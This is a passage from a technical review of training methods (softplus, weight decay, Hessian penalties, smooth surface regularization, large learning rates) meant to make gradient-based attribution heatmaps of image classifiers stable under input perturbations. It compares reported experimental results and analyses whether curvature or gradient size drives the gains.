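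However, the heatmap then explains a different model from the one that made the prediction. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, tested the accuracy of networks after such a replacement. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained to distinguish ten kinds of object fell from 77% to 10%, the same as random guessing. Its explanations were the most stable in the comparison, with a measured sensitivity of 0.00. They used a different network from VGG-16, so the loss may be smaller in other networks, but a network's accuracy after the replacement is worth checking before anyone relies on its heatmaps.

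### Training with weight decay, softplus and a Hessian penalty

Training the network with softplus from the start avoids this mismatch. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues combined it with weight decay and a Hessian penalty. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step, which also shrinks the products of norms in the bounds. The Hessian penalty adds the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the sum of its squared entries) to the training loss.

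Computing the whole Hessian H for every image would be too slow, but an estimate of its squared Frobenius norm is enough for the penalty. If v is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the average of ‖Hv‖² equals this squared norm. For F(y) = y₁y₂, for example, Hv = (v₂, v₁), so the average of ‖Hv‖² is 2, which matches the sum of the squared entries of H (two 1s and two 0s). Software can calculate Hv without calculating H by differentiating the number v · ∇F. Using one random vector per image gave an error of about 6%.

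They trained well over a hundred versions of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. To measure stability, they added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and computed the correlation between the heatmaps before and after. The table shows the results for the plain gradient with a noise level of 2.5% of the pixel range. ReLU networks have no entry for the Hessian because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

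| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian penalty | Test accuracy | Correlation | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ReLU | none | 85.8% | 0.32 | – |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | none | 88.6% | 0.45 | – |
| 0.005 | ReLU | none | 86.1% | 0.62 | – |
| none | Softplus, β = 10 | none | 85.6% | 0.34 | 504 |
| none | Softplus, β = 1 | none | 85.6% | 0.61 | 59 |
| none | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.00001 | 85.6% | 0.84 | 8.5 |
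| 0.005 | Softplus, β = 10 | none | 86.1% | 0.64 | 9.5 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.000001 | 88.2% | 0.73 | 18 |

Each remedy raised the correlation. Moderate amounts reduced accuracy little or not at all, but stronger settings reduced it more. Without weight decay, a Hessian penalty of 0.01 raised the correlation to 0.94 but lowered accuracy to 80.1%, and a weight decay of 0.01 in a ReLU network lowered accuracy to 81.4%.

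They compared five attribution methods on the network in the first row and the one in the last row:

| Attribution | Original network | With all three remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layerwise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

IG improved substantially, although the penalty acts only at the training images and IG also uses gradients on the way from the baseline.

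The paper calls its noisy images adversarially perturbed, but the noise is random, so the experiment does not show how well these networks would withstand the 2019 attack. All of the networks also use max pooling, which gives them kinks even with softplus.

Dombrowski and colleagues support weight decay with a separate theorem for ReLU networks. Let P be the product of the Frobenius norms of all the weight matrices. They prove that if an attacker follows a path of constant output that crosses N kinks, the gradient changes by at most √N · P. The gradient's norm never exceeds P, so any two gradients differ by at most 2P, and the theorem adds nothing to this bound when there are four or more kinks. The theorem also gives no Lipschitz constant, because it limits the size of the gradient's jumps but not the distance over which they occur.

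### A penalty for ReLU networks

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* proposes Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), a curvature penalty that works with ReLU. Between kinks, a ReLU network's logits are linear in the input and have no curvature, but the training loss is still curved because of the softmax that converts logits to probabilities. SSR penalizes the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian.

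With two classes, this eigenvalue is easy to calculate. If w is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, and p is the probability of one of the classes, the eigenvalue is

p(1 − p) · ‖w‖².

Training can reduce the penalty by making w shorter or the network more confident. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, lowers p(1 − p) from 0.09 to 0.0099. The penalty does not depend on how w changes at a kink. Two models with logit differences |y₁ − y₂| and y₁ − y₂ both have ‖w‖² = 2 everywhere off the diagonal. They also have the same p(1 − p) at every input, because swapping p and 1 − p does not change the product. They therefore receive the same penalty, but only the model with |y₁ − y₂| has a kink at which IG jumps.

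The experiments used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and attacked 500 images, changing each pixel value by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. One attack lowered the scores of the 20 most important pixels, and the other was a version of the 2019 attack. The next table shows the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the IG heatmaps before and after the attack, averaged over the four sizes of change on a logarithmic scale. Adversarial training trains the network on images altered to change its prediction. IG-NORM penalizes changes in IG directly.

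| Training | Attack on top pixels | 2019 attack | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.20 | not given |
| SSR | 0.12 | 0.11 | 81.2% |
| Adversarial training | 0.12 | 0.10 | 82.9% |
| IG-NORM | 0.02 | 0.01 | 49.5% |

A cosine distance of 0.20 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and 0.12 to one of 28 degrees. SSR made IG more stable, but the attacks still changed the heatmaps noticeably. Without an accuracy figure for standard training, it is unclear how much SSR reduces accuracy. In a separate test with stronger penalties, training accuracy fell from 81% to 62%.

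IG-NORM reached almost perfect stability with a network that misclassified half of its training images. Its heatmaps may be stable largely because the network had learned little, so IG-NORM is a poor example of a useful remedy.

### Training with a large learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues raise the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, instead of adding a penalty. This can limit curvature because large steps overshoot sharply curved minima. For example, if a single parameter θ has the loss kθ²/2, the curvature is k and the slope is kθ, so a step with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηk)θ. Repeated steps shrink θ towards the minimum at 0 only if k is below 2/η. This limits the curvature to 200 when η = 0.01 and to 20 when η = 0.1.

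This concerns curvature with respect to the parameters, and attributions depend on derivatives with respect to the input. The first layer connects the two. It computes Wx, so a change in W and a change in x affect the rest of the network through the same product. If δ is the derivative of the output with respect to Wx, the gradient for the weights has length ‖δ‖ · ‖x‖, and the gradient for the input has length at most ‖W‖ · ‖δ‖. Therefore

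‖∇ₓF‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_W F‖.

Small parameter gradients thus lead to small input gradients, as long as ‖W‖ does not grow too much. The proof then estimates the curvature of the loss from the size of the logit gradients, as SSR does. It also assumes that training is close to convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that a ratio related to ‖x‖/‖W‖ does not fall as the learning rate rises. The result describes an average trend and does not guarantee that a particular network will be more stable.

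The experiments used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, both trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. An attack searched for a perturbation of length at most 1, compared with about 388 for a typical image, that changed the direction of the gradient of the log-probability as much as possible. Sensitivity is the distance between the gradients before and after the perturbation, each scaled to length 1, minus a small term for changes in the output. Lower sensitivity is better.

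| Training | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |
| Softplus from the start | 0.10 | 75% | 0.07 | 63% |
| Explicit penalty | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% | 0.08 | 68% |

On the ResNet-50, the attack turned the gradient by about 35 degrees after standard training and about 6 degrees after training with a large learning rate, which also raised accuracy. Training with the explicit penalty worked equally well but took about four times as long. The transformer needed a smaller learning rate in the final layer to keep training stable. Its gain was modest because the standard model was already fairly stable.

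Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested IG and found that the sensitivities of different gradient-based methods were highly correlated. The benefit often did not extend to explanations based on a transformer's attention weights. The standard networks were trained with a conservative learning rate, chosen so that all of the other methods could train with it. They are therefore not the strongest possible comparison, and part of the improvement may come from better training in general.

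### Curvature or gradient size?

All three groups of training experiments use correlation, cosine distance, or the distance between vectors of length 1. These measures ignore the overall size of the scores, so smaller scores alone cannot explain the improvements.

But these measures do not isolate L either, because the direction of a gradient depends on L relative to the gradient's length. Consider

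F(y) = c · y₁ + y₁y₂,

whose gradient is (c + y₂, y₁) and whose L is 1 for every c. Moving the input from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0) turns the gradient by 5.7 degrees if c = 1 but by only 0.57 degrees if c = 10. The larger c makes the heatmap steadier without reducing the curvature. It also increases M, so the bound in Theorem 4 gets worse. A training method can therefore improve the measured stability while the Lipschitz constant of IG rises.

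Two of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2020 experiment suggest that this distinction matters in practice. The network with strong weight decay and the one with only a Hessian penalty had similar Hessian norms (9.5 and 8.5) and similar accuracy, yet their correlations were 0.64 and 0.84. One plausible reason is that weight decay also shortened the gradients, so the same curvature turned them further. The first network's smaller average weight norm (4.8, compared with 20.6 in the second) fits this explanation, but Dombrowski and colleagues did not report gradient lengths.

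The Hessian penalty provides the best evidence that curvature itself matters. In training without weight decay, it reduced the average Hessian norm from 504 to 8.5, but the average weight norm only from 30 to 21. Accuracy did not change, and the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.84. The results for SSR and the large learning rate are harder to interpret because both methods act through the size of the logit gradients, so they probably lower M too. The explicit penalty in the 2026 comparison is also harder to interpret because it penalizes the input gradient rather than its rate of change. Adversarial training, which does not target curvature directly, stabilized IG about as well as SSR.

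None of these experiments tests Theorem 4 itself, because the networks have kinks from ReLU or max pooling and so have no finite L. A direct test would use a network without kinks, vary the Hessian penalty while holding the average gradient length constant, and measure the absolute change in IG under attack.
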